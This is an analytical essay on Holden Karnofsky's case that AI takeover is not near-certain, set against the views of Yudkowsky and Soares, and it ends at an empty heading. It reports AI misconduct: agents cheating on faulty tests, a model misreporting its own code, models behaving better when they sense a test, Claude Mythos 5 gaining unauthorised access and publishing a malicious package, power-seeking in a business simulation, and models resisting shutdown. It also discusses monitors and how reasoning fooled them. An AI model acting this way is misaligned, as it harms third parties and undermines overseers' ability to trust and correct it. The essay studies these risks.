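# Holden Karnofsky's case against near-certain AI doom

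## What Karnofsky claimed, and the view it opposed

Holden Karnofsky is an American AI safety researcher who spent most of his career in philanthropy. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2014. In March 2023 he published "Success without dignity", an essay arguing that humanity could avoid an AI takeover even if it handled the danger badly. A takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world from humans, whether or not they kill people. Karnofsky was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, believe catastrophe is nearly certain if AI development continues as it has.

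Much of the disagreement concerns alignment, which means getting an AI to aim at what its developers intend. Karnofsky does not think alignment is solved, and he wrote in the essay that danger is likely by default, but he rejects the view that it is nearly certain.

Karnofsky has a personal interest in the matter. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is co-founder and president of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as he notes in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He joined Anthropic himself in 2025, and the introduction to a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, mentions his big financial stake in its success. (Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that produced both interviews.) If doom were nearly certain, it would be hard to defend building frontier AI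 at all, so his conclusion favors his family's interests. That is a reason to check his reasoning carefully, though it does not make any of it wrong.

The word "doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, comes from a different essay, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), published on 13 March, one day before Karnofsky's. Alexander estimated the risk at about 33% and listed other people's estimates, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. He listed Karnofsky at 50%, but "on a somewhat related question", so that figure is not an estimate of human extinction and is not comparable with the others. The two essays share a central idea. Alexander expects several generations of fairly cooperative AI before any system could kill everyone, and he hopes those generations will help to prevent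 it. He also gives the pessimists' answer, that some of these AIs may be sleeper agents.

### "Death with dignity" and the logistic success curve

Karnofsky's title plays on a post known as "Death with dignity", which Yudkowsky published on April Fools' Day 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and proposed that people work towards dying with slightly more dignity instead. His pessimism was sincere despite the date, and he has since put the chance of doom above 95%.

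Yudkowsky's reasons in the post are partly technical and partly about institutions. If a researcher finds signs that a new system is planning to deceive its operators, he argued, the project will continue, because nobody can tell management how to fix the problem and competitors are close behind. If the two most careful laboratories hold back, he wrote, a less careful one destroys the world perhaps a year later.

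In the post, Yudkowsky measures "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of survival. Plotting *p* against this quantity gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. When *p* is close to zero, a piece of work can double the odds while barely changing the probability.

Yudkowsky had worked through the numbers in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue between a security expert and an investor in a badly run drone company. The expert puts the odds against the company at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice, tactfully given, might quintuple its chances, making the odds 200,000 to 1, but both figures round to a 0.0% chance of success. The expert adds that if a project starts with a 15% chance, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

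The curve has no threshold below which effort achieves nothing, though people often describe it that way, and Karnofsky himself spoke of a "critical threshold" when he explained the idea in 2025. The same fivefold improvement in the odds that makes no visible difference to the drone company would raise a project's chance of success from 10% to about 36%. So one can accept the curve and still dispute humanity's place on it, as Karnofsky did in 2023: "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". He has since guessed at why MIRI puts humanity there, telling 80,000 Hours that MIRI seems to assume an advanced AI will ruthlessly optimise the world for something, so that developers either hit exactly the right target or everyone dies. He added that he had tried hard to understand this view and failed.

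What people should do depends on the odds of survival. Karnofsky says many pessimists believe that only a miracle can save us, so the only useful work is buying time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. If the odds are less extreme, ordinary work also helps, including security, technical standards, decent relations with regulators and clear public communication. He even suspected that the pessimists' attitude was self-serving for people who dislike that sort of work. This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who told his readers to keep fighting and avoid comforting schemes so that they could exploit a lucky break if one came. But Yudkowsky thought such a break very unlikely, while Karnofsky thinks that kind of luck is quite ordinary.

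MIRI has not softened its position since. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is its thesis. "It" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, built with anything like current methods. The thesis is conditional, so it would not be refuted if the world stopped before building superintelligence. One defender of the book, who shares its pessimism, concedes that a non-expert who finished this short popular book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would be making a mistake, because their confidence rests on years of failed attempts to find a solution.

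Karnofsky also disagrees with the second half of the title. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that even if AIs with alien values took over, it was unclear that everyone would die. Leaving humans one planet might take a tiny share of such AIs' resources, and they would need little reason to do it. He still thinks a takeover would be a disaster. Because his figures count takeovers, they refer to a different event from MIRI's claim that everyone dies.

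### What Karnofsky's numbers measure

In "Success without dignity", Karnofsky wrote that humanity had a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover in what he called a minimal-dignity future, where the field working on AI takeover neither grows nor makes surprising discoveries after 2023. A footnote explains "nontrivial" as more than 10%. The figure is therefore a lower bound on the chance of success under deliberately poor conditions. Most people would not call it optimistic, since it is compatible with a nearly 90% chance of takeover in that future. It also leaves out other dangers, such as people misusing AI that obeys them.

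In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. He was discussing a "nearcast", his term for a scenario in which transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one. When he quoted the line again in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he replaced the words about the nearcast with an ellipsis. At least one public tally of doom estimates now lists his probability as "10–90%", but he was criticizing other people's confidence and did not give a forecast of his own.

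The summary 80,000 Hours published with Karnofsky's July 2025 interview put him at roughly 50/50 on things going well even if humanity stays reckless. In the interview itself he was slightly more hopeful, saying "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job", which he called a subjective guess. He also said "more than 50/50", but about the narrower question of whether well-behaved AIs with most of the world's resources would prevail over hostile ones. A happy ending also requires more than avoiding AI takeover. Asked about humans using AI to seize power permanently, he called it a serious risk that had received too little attention and put its probability below 50%.

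The 10% figure is a floor and the 50% figure is a central guess, and "no growth in the field" is a different condition from "a horrible job", so these numbers don't show a rise in his estimate. Karnofsky does say that he has become more hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours about a private memo titled "Less Dignity, More Hope", in which he judged that society's response had been worse than he expected and the technical news somewhat better. Asked in the same interview to rate humanity's handling of AI from 0 to 10, he said it was probably close to 0.

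For comparison, Soares in 2022 put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes from misaligned AI alone above 90%. Karnofsky's view is closer to his than the headline figures suggest. The two had debated at length in writing whether an AI can do important research without becoming dangerous, and Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. In the 2023 essay, he said he could imagine being about 70% confident that Soares was right if he did a lot more thinking, but he did not see how most people could be justified in being certain.

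### Two stages

Karnofsky's picture of success has two stages. The first, which he calls the initial alignment problem, is to build AI that is both safe and "human-level-ish". Such AI roughly matches human abilities, with its own strengths and weaknesses, but does not far exceed them. He thinks this problem might be trivial or extremely hard, depending on facts about training that nobody could settle in 2023. An AI at this stage need not be perfectly aligned, because it could want some things its developers did not intend and still do useful work, as most employees do, provided it is not bent on gaining power over humans.

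Even after one laboratory has built safe AI, another could build AI that is careless, malicious or far more capable. The deployment problem is how to prevent catastrophe from then on. Karnofsky's answer relies on the labour of the safe AIs. He said in 2025 that running large numbers of them at high speed for a few months could produce the equivalent of thousands or even millions of person-years of research. They might find a cheap method of alignment that everyone adopts, demonstrate the danger so plainly that governments impose strict rules, or become so good at finding and patching security holes that even very capable AIs could be contained. He thinks any of these could leave misaligned AIs rare and outnumbered.

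Karnofsky listed the three objections he had heard most often. AI might quickly pass human level before anyone could use human-level AI. Human-level ability might already come with dangerous ambitions. A few hostile AIs might be able to do catastrophic damage even when friendly ones greatly outnumber them. He called each objection plausible but less than 50% likely.

### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky took "luck could be enough" as the strong default, because AI takeover is a fairly specific event and the conditions of a minimal-dignity future do not constrain the world very much. He therefore did not think he owed a detailed argument, and he placed the burden of proof on anyone who says that takeover is assured in all such futures. He also pointed out that successful human ventures tend to look terrible from close up, so an effort can have many visible flaws and still succeed.

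A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, accepted that the burden of proof lay with the pessimists but denied that the default was strong. The commenter wrote that people who introduce a revolutionary technology have almost never shown much foresight about its long-term effects. The makers of social media did little to prevent its harms, and the food industry did little about obesity. On this view, the phrase "avoiding catastrophe by luck" wrongly suggests that things go well unless something intervenes, when in fact humanity has never really steered its technology and would need an unusual improvement in how it does so to get a good outcome.

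Both arguments depend on how one describes the outcomes. "AI takes over" sounds specific, but so does "humans keep control of machines much more capable than themselves", and Soares has said that most of the space of outcomes is ruin. Priors of this sort can rule out certainty, and Karnofsky's claim of "more than 10%" requires little more than that, but they can't show whether the probability is 30% or 80%. The commenter came to much the same view, saying that arguments about the difficulty of alignment and the speed of AI progress matter far more than such priors, and that probably nobody yet knows enough to be very confident about those arguments.

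Yudkowsky did not accept even the modest default. In "Death with dignity" he claimed that a plan which seems 40% likely to work in a complicated and untested domain has no real chance, because most surprises will be bad. He compared alignment to rocketry, where an engineer's misunderstanding makes the rocket explode rather than fly further. The comparison assumes that success requires something as exacting as a working rocket. Karnofsky doubts that assumption, so the comparison cannot settle their disagreement.

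Soares is confident because he thinks doom is disjunctive, meaning that there are many separate ways to fail and any one is enough. To avoid doom, in his view, researchers must see every lethal technical problem in time to solve it. The organisation that builds the AI must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under pressure. Its secrets must not leak, competitors must leave it enough time, and governments must not intervene clumsily. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses the same pattern of argument on a smaller scale to explain why AI should quickly outstrip humans in science and engineering. Software runs faster than brains and improves with more computing power, engineers can optimise it directly for mathematics, and any one such advantage might suffice.

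In an invented case, there are three ways to fail, each with a 40% chance. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, so failure is likely even though each one is less likely than not. If they either all happen or all don't, the chance of avoiding failure is 60%.

The same calculation can be applied to Karnofsky's own three objections, although he did not do this himself. If each had a just under 50% chance of causing failure, and they were independent and the only ways to fail, the chance of success would be just above 12.5%, which is still higher than his 10%. A fourth independent danger of the same size would lower it to about 6%. The result therefore depends a good deal on how many dangers are counted and how closely they are linked.

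Which outcome an analyst breaks into steps also matters. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy instead listed the things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk by 2070 was at least 5%. Soares called that number "much too low" in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith had asked how the world might avoid a catastrophe. Lifland thought the better question was how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. His objection is reasonable, but the reverse objection applies to a list of everything that must go right.

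Soares grants that his conditions are correlated and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their probabilities. He remains pessimistic because he thinks the common cause is human competence, which he rates very low. His main evidence is the American government's response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. Karnofsky agrees that much of the policy was senseless or even harmful, but he uses the pandemic to argue against such pessimism, because vaccines still arrived quickly and greatly reduced the danger.

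In 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised the problem of many separate risks with Karnofsky. Karnofsky answered that most of the things that could go wrong would be bad but would not end civilisation. He also said the risks are linked, because if the first human-level AIs are willing to help, they can work on all the later problems at once. In his view, then, the later risks all depend on how those first AIs turn out, and even a careless civilisation could get lucky with that.

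## Why the first human-level AIs might be safe enough

Karnofsky's hope for the first human-level-ish AIs depends on how companies train them. Companies first pretrain a model to predict a vast amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Karnofsky thought that alignment at human level could be anything from trivial to "fiendishly hard", depending on four unknowns in this process.

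### Four unknowns about training

One unknown is how accurate the rewards are. Suppose the people grading an AI's answers share a popular misconception about history. They will mark down the correct answer and reward the AI for repeating their mistake. If this happens often enough, the AI may learn to tell graders what they want to hear. The danger grows the more an AI can raise its score by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering its supervisors. Karnofsky thought companies had ordinary commercial reasons to make rewards accurate, and that fairly moderate spending might be enough.

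Even accurate rewards don't determine what an AI learns. An AI trained to write summaries that readers rate highly might learn to do what the reader is hoping for, or to do whatever gets a high rating. Both lessons produce the same summaries while readers check them against the original, but different ones when readers stop checking. Karnofsky hoped AIs would learn the intended lesson more naturally, because pretraining on human writing gives a model a good grasp of what people mean by their requests. He admitted that pretraining also teaches a model what fooling someone looks like. But an AI of roughly human ability might find it hard to fool people who run even basic audits, in which case training would discourage it from trying.

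What earns the reward also matters. In outcome-based training, people score only the result of many unsupervised steps. The alternative is to approve or reject each step. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky compared two ways of asking an AI for code. It could be asked to write the code a particular human would write, or to write whatever code achieves a goal. The second request leaves room for methods that nobody anticipated, including dishonest ones. He guessed that it would also get more done, so competition would favour it.

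The last unknown is whether capable AIs tend to become maximisers, systems that push some quantity as far as it will go. An ordinary assistant asked to find a cheap flight stops at a good fare. A maximiser has a reason to keep looking, and more money, more computing power and freedom from being switched off would all help it look. Theorists call these convergent instrumental subgoals because they are useful for almost any goal. Soares thinks an AI can't do useful research without this dangerous kind of reasoning. Karnofsky thinks this is an open question. He told 80,000 Hours that more capable people do not seem to him more single-minded, and gave himself as an example of someone who doesn't really know what he wants.

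Karnofsky's argument does not require all four to go well. For example, an AI trained on sloppy rewards, but with no tendency to maximise anything, might flatter and cheat without aiming to take control of the world.

### Remedies that need luck but no breakthrough

Karnofsky also thought some known countermeasures might work without new insights. He had described the available strategies, and why they might fail, in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022).

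Developers could train some AIs as watchdogs over others, rewarding them for criticisms that hold up when humans investigate. A watchdog has different incentives from the AI it audits, and deceiving it may be like deceiving a copy of oneself, which is probably harder than deceiving a person. In a private memo that 80,000 Hours quoted, Karnofsky imagined being an AI watched by three others while someone probed his brain. He thought his plans for taking over the world would feel "pretty hopeless". He conceded that this approach could fail if the AIs cooperated against their human supervisors, or if their arguments became too difficult for humans to judge, as if an eight-year-old had to referee two adults accusing each other of lying.

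Another countermeasure is adversarial training: searching for situations where an AI misbehaves and training the misbehaviour away. Companies might invest in this just to avoid lawsuits. Karnofsky concedes that a more advanced AI may notice signs that it is in a test, and there is now some evidence of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% against 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. Still, if a model behaves better when it knows it is in a test, developers can't rely on tests to find the behaviour they want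 to train away.

Developers could also train an AI on its own internal states, for example by penalising activity associated with dishonesty, but the AI might learn to disguise that activity. Karnofsky thought this might be too hard for a human-level AI, though he expected it to become more likely in more advanced ones. He expected the other two methods to weaken as well, so all three support only the first stage of his argument.

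### The growth of reinforcement learning

Karnofsky was optimistic in 2023 partly because companies then trained their best models with a great deal of pretraining, followed by only "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". An AI trained that way has had few opportunities to gain by deceiving anyone. He guessed that this would get worse as companies used more outcome-based training.

The phrase "tiny amounts" is plainly out of date. Reinforcement learning has since become central enough that pausing it makes news, although the reports don't give its share of all training. In 2026, OpenAI paused its largest run to study what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment" (Heath, 2026). The company also said that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored systems. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments,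 the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training has resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) links the pause to incidents the company had disclosed in July. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies have named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

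In 2025, Karnofsky said that AI training had turned out better than he expected. He had assumed that companies would tell an AI to make money by any means, leave it alone for a long time and then reward it according to the result. Instead they mostly used short tasks with checkable answers, especially in programming, because such tasks are easier to run and had worked better than he expected. He compared an AI trained this way to someone who has spent their whole life as a software engineer at a company, and who has probably learned some deception and office politics but doesn't necessarily want to rule the world. Humans, by contrast, evolved under selection for a single goal that they had a lifetime to pursue by any method, including accumulating power for decades first, and even that made them only partly power-seeking.

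Wiblin objected that an AI rewarded for tricking people into believing it had finished a task might learn to deceive them whenever it can get away with it. Karnofsky agreed that nobody knows how such lessons generalise. He also thought there was a high chance that companies would eventually train AIs in ways that encourage power-seeking, because they would want systems good at open-ended, ambitious work and would probably rush. He hopes that AIs able to automate AI research will arrive before then and help make the later training safe.

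This reply depends on tasks staying short and narrow. Karnofsky allowed that they might stretch to days if they stayed limited to things like coding and research. Models now work alone for longer, and some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 ran for 10 to 34 hours. Training tasks may be shorter than those tests, but the argument increasingly depends on narrowness alone.

### Misaligned AI and power-seeking AI

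Karnofsky distinguishes misalignment from misaligned power-seeking, a term he takes from Carlsmith. As far as he can tell, Yudkowsky hardly makes this distinction. A misaligned AI behaves in ways its developers did not want. For example, it might care more about fun and less about health than they intended. A misaligned power-seeking AI also tries to gain power over humans to get its way.

In 2025 Karnofsky thought misalignment was obvious. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", which he doubted anyone intended, and coding models disguised failed work as successful. Power-seeking seemed rare, though. Many researchers were looking for it, and he thought the closest thing they had found was a version of Claude that resisted attempts to stop it caring about animals. Some models had done alarming things in tests to avoid being shut down, but he wasn't sure how representative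 those cases were. Nobody had seen a model set up a copy of itself that could not be shut down, or move money into its own bank account.

Karnofsky applies his comparison with human workers even to AIs that want power. Many people would take over the world if they could, but they can't, so most of them follow the rules. AIs of similar ability might do the same under fairly modest safeguards.

The comparison to a single ambitious employee is weaker for AIs in large numbers, which have opportunities that one employee lacks. Karnofsky's plan involves running a great many AIs at high speed, and he had written earlier that AIs with merely human-like abilities might come to outnumber humans and take control. The claim that these AIs won't be able to take over therefore depends partly on the claim that most of them won't try, or at least won't try together.

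Karnofsky doubted that models in 2025 were hiding power-seeking, because they were still too unreliable and prone to making things up. That reason for trusting the apparent absence of power-seeking is now somewhat weaker, since some models work for a day without help or cheat less when told they are being tested.

### Cheating among AI agents

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. It matters here because the habit may spread beyond the task where the model learned it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined how reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites their study among several in which such tendencies spread to unrelated tasks. Karnofsky said nobody could yet predict this kind of generalisation.

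Vaid's own experiments used released models without further training. The 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. It could also submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

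When Vaid added just one sentence telling single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so most of the effect did not carry over to a new conversation.

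In one experiment that bears directly on Karnofsky's watchdogs, catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after a second, although warnings helped much less once the cheat had been recorded as accepted.

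None of these agents sought money, influence or protection from shutdown, so the study provides evidence about cheating but little evidence about power-seeking. It does cast doubt on the idea that developers can certify one AI as safe and then run thousands of copies together. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

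### When models went after money and access

Incidents outside the laboratory come closer to power-seeking. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

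Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email account to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for registering the account. When this failed, it found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

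Money and access are classic instrumental subgoals, but Mythos 5 pursued them only to finish its exercise. Anthropic found no evidence of coordination between agents, attempts to evade oversight or goals beyond the assigned task, and blamed the behavior on recklessness and biased reasoning. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the target was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

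Karnofsky's distinction still holds, though it is less comforting than it was in 2025. An AI can do serious harm while pursuing a narrow task, and a bigger task would give it reason to acquire more resources. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and its first account was too generous. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, relying on what Claude said it believed, but it later withdrew that interpretation. The independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate.

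The UK AI Security Institute saw related behaviour in a separate test that deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic also checked whether its AI monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors, which can block an action, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because its reasoning convinced them that everything was simulated. That failure would not have involved AIs conspiring with their watchdogs, which Karnofsky had worried about.

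The best evidence that power-seeking isn't rare comes from Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes "deceptive and power-seeking behavior" by three earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 then behaved better, but Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier behavior. Running a business for profit is close to the "make me money" instruction that Karnofsky feared companies would one day train on, and the models already seek power when given that sort of job, though market power in a simulation is far less than control of the world.

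### Signs of progress, and the trouble with measuring it

There is a reasonable case that alignment is tractable. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of training. Karnofsky hoped ordinary engineering of this kind would be enough, and it seems to help.

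Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further and calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the actual training process and the company's alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are reasonably independent. But if models behave differently when they recognise a test, experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones could both mislead, which the report lists among its limitations.

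The newest models make that limitation more pressing. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low in its system card, the published account of the model's testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed but objected to the card's treatment of autonomous AI research. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of audit transcripts the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

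The cheating figures have the same problem. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, while Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's teams, cheated about 30% of the time. The results looked so good that peralice at first suspected the graders of raising false alarms. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code, hiding what its solutions did.

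Much of the argument that alignment remains hard comes from Anthropic itself. Its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, and it says that reducing reward hacking and improving monitoring become harder as models advance. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky described a deeper difficulty, which he called the King Lear problem. An AI may behave well while humans are in control and differently once it has the chance to take over, and nobody can run a clean test of that situation. Lower rates of cheating are some evidence of what an AI would do then, but this evidence weakens as models get better at recognising tests.

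## Whether AIs could do the safety research in time

If the first human-level-ish AIs turn out to be safe enough to use, whether they can solve the deployment problem depends heavily on how much they could do in a short time.

Training a large model costs far more than running it. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander passes on a worry that a developer able to train a dangerous AI could afford to run hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky's hope that AIs could do the safety research in time relies on the same difference in cost. As a hypothetical example, 100,000 copies working at ten times human speed for three months would do 250,000 person-years of work.

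Karnofsky thought AIs would be well suited to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because they could run huge numbers of analyses. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that AIs might also invent ways to enforce agreements between developers who don't trust each other, or something like antivirus software for dangerous AI. Safety work would not have to keep pace with capabilities research for long, because one decisive result could be enough, such as an alignment method that takes few resources or a lasting advantage for defenders in cybersecurity. Humans and aligned AIs could then use their greater numbers to push for standards and monitoring that keep misaligned AIs rare.

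### Limited AI and the race with capabilities

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky suggested that developers might start with limited AIs. A "myopic" AI would have aims only for the next few hours, so it would have no reason to behave well now in order to gain power next year. A narrow AI might be good at alignment research but know too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone. Developers could also combine limited AIs into teams. One AI might consider hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, while a faster one learns to imitate its choices and others divide up the work. Karnofsky warned that such a team could be more capable than its members but also more dangerous. He also expected AIs without these limits to be more useful eventually, so developers would have to accept weaker systems for a while.

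Karnofsky also conceded that AIs that can do alignment research may be able to do huge amounts of research on making AI more capable. His plan therefore needs the leading developers to put safety research first until they can make the more powerful systems safe.

Soares, of MIRI, replies that he expects AIs to be useful for capabilities research long before they are useful for alignment. He expects that anyone who could see in detail how a modern AI works would find a tangled mess. Untangling it might eventually show people how to aim the AI, but he thinks it would first show them how to make the AI work better. Karnofsky's point that safety work needs only one decisive result doesn't fully resolve this problem, because that result still has to come before the dangerous system.

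Some people automating alignment research share part of the worry. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AIs test hundreds of ideas, which was possible because each test took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. They note that harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and that studying those could take many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, and a million person-years of labour would not remove that delay.

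### The dialogue with Soares

Soares's more basic objection is that an AI able to do the research would already be dangerous. He and Karnofsky debated this claim in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed before Karnofsky published it.

They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humans, pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, and does not reliably avoid obviously dangerous acts such as releasing a bioweapon. Reliably avoiding such acts is a fairly modest requirement, because an AI could meet it without sharing human values or accepting being switched off in every conceivable situation. They also agreed that ambitious outcome-based training would probably fail to meet this requirement, because such training pushes an AI towards those subgoals and teaches it to avoid only the acts that its overseers can notice and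 punish. Both wanted AI that could do much more than help people write code: it should produce new insights and change the direction of research.

Karnofsky then described a training method that he considered unusually safe, to see whether Soares would still expect trouble. Developers would build a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and pretrain it until it had the raw ability to do a top alignment researcher's job. They would then use perhaps ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. Alice pursues some instrumental subgoals, as everybody does, but she would never release a bioweapon. Both men agreed that a fully faithful copy of her should be safe.

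Soares thought the model would become dangerous before it could imitate Alice faithfully. He pictured it as a collection of small pattern-matchers that gain influence when their predictions succeed. Simple patterns are enough at first, such as "when Alice finishes examining one neuron, she starts on another". But once Alice has decoded every neuron in a network, she must decide what to do next. A model with only shallow patterns will act aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. To predict her next step, it needs patterns like working out what the project is for, gaining options and removing obstacles. These are convergent instrumental subgoals, and they would keep operating when the model moved on to research nobody had done before. A researcher who keeps asking what she is trying to achieve sometimes changes her goals, and Soares thought the model might change its goals too.

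Soares expected an AI to need much more training to reliably avoid dangerous acts than to pursue subgoals. Human writing is full of people pursuing subgoals, but it gives weaker evidence about why they avoid terrible acts. For example, Alice might refuse to murder a stranger for research money because she is kind, or because she secretly wants to conquer the world and the murder would be a bad plan. A model can predict her refusal without learning which explanation is true. He also thought mistakes in pursuing subgoals tend to get corrected, because the AI notices that it isn't gaining anything, while nothing similar corrects a mistake in its scruples.

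Soares was about 85% confident in this view. He said his confidence came from imagining a game in which one player describes how the AI might go wrong after training and the other looks for training data that would have prevented it. He admitted the game was hard to judge because everything in it was made up.

Karnofsky replied that a realistic amount of training might be enough to stop an AI from doing egregiously awful things. He also doubted that research needs so much reflection, and could imagine an AI that was "dumb in many ways" and still did excellent alignment research. He thought this second reply might matter more, because without it he would find it much less plausible that an AI could reliably avoid doing awful things. The exchange moved him somewhat, and he came to see Soares's story as a plausible way for alignment to be very hard even when the training looks benign.

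Karnofsky said that if the Alice method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, he would expect more realistic methods to share some of its advantages, and luck could be enough. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think humanity needed big advances in interpretability, in using AIs to check each other, or in training itself. These thresholds are low enough to help his case. He could imagine reaching 70% confidence in Soares's view, but that would still leave a 30% chance that Soares was wrong. Soares's own 85% confidence leaves 15%, which falls between the thresholds. Even if Soares is wrong, though, the method might fail for some other reason.

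A LessWrong reviewer of the dialogue later concluded that neither side had a decisive case. The reviewer thought Karnofsky was relying on an imperfect copy of Alice. A very accurate copy might do drastic things in situations the real Alice never faced, and plenty of real humans would abuse unlimited power. A poor copy would be useless for research, and there may be no copy in between that is both safe and useful. The reviewer also questioned why a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough, an objection that has become stronger because companies now use far more reinforcement learning. Even if Karnofsky was right about Alice, the systems companies build are less safe than his example.

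### Applying their test in late 2026

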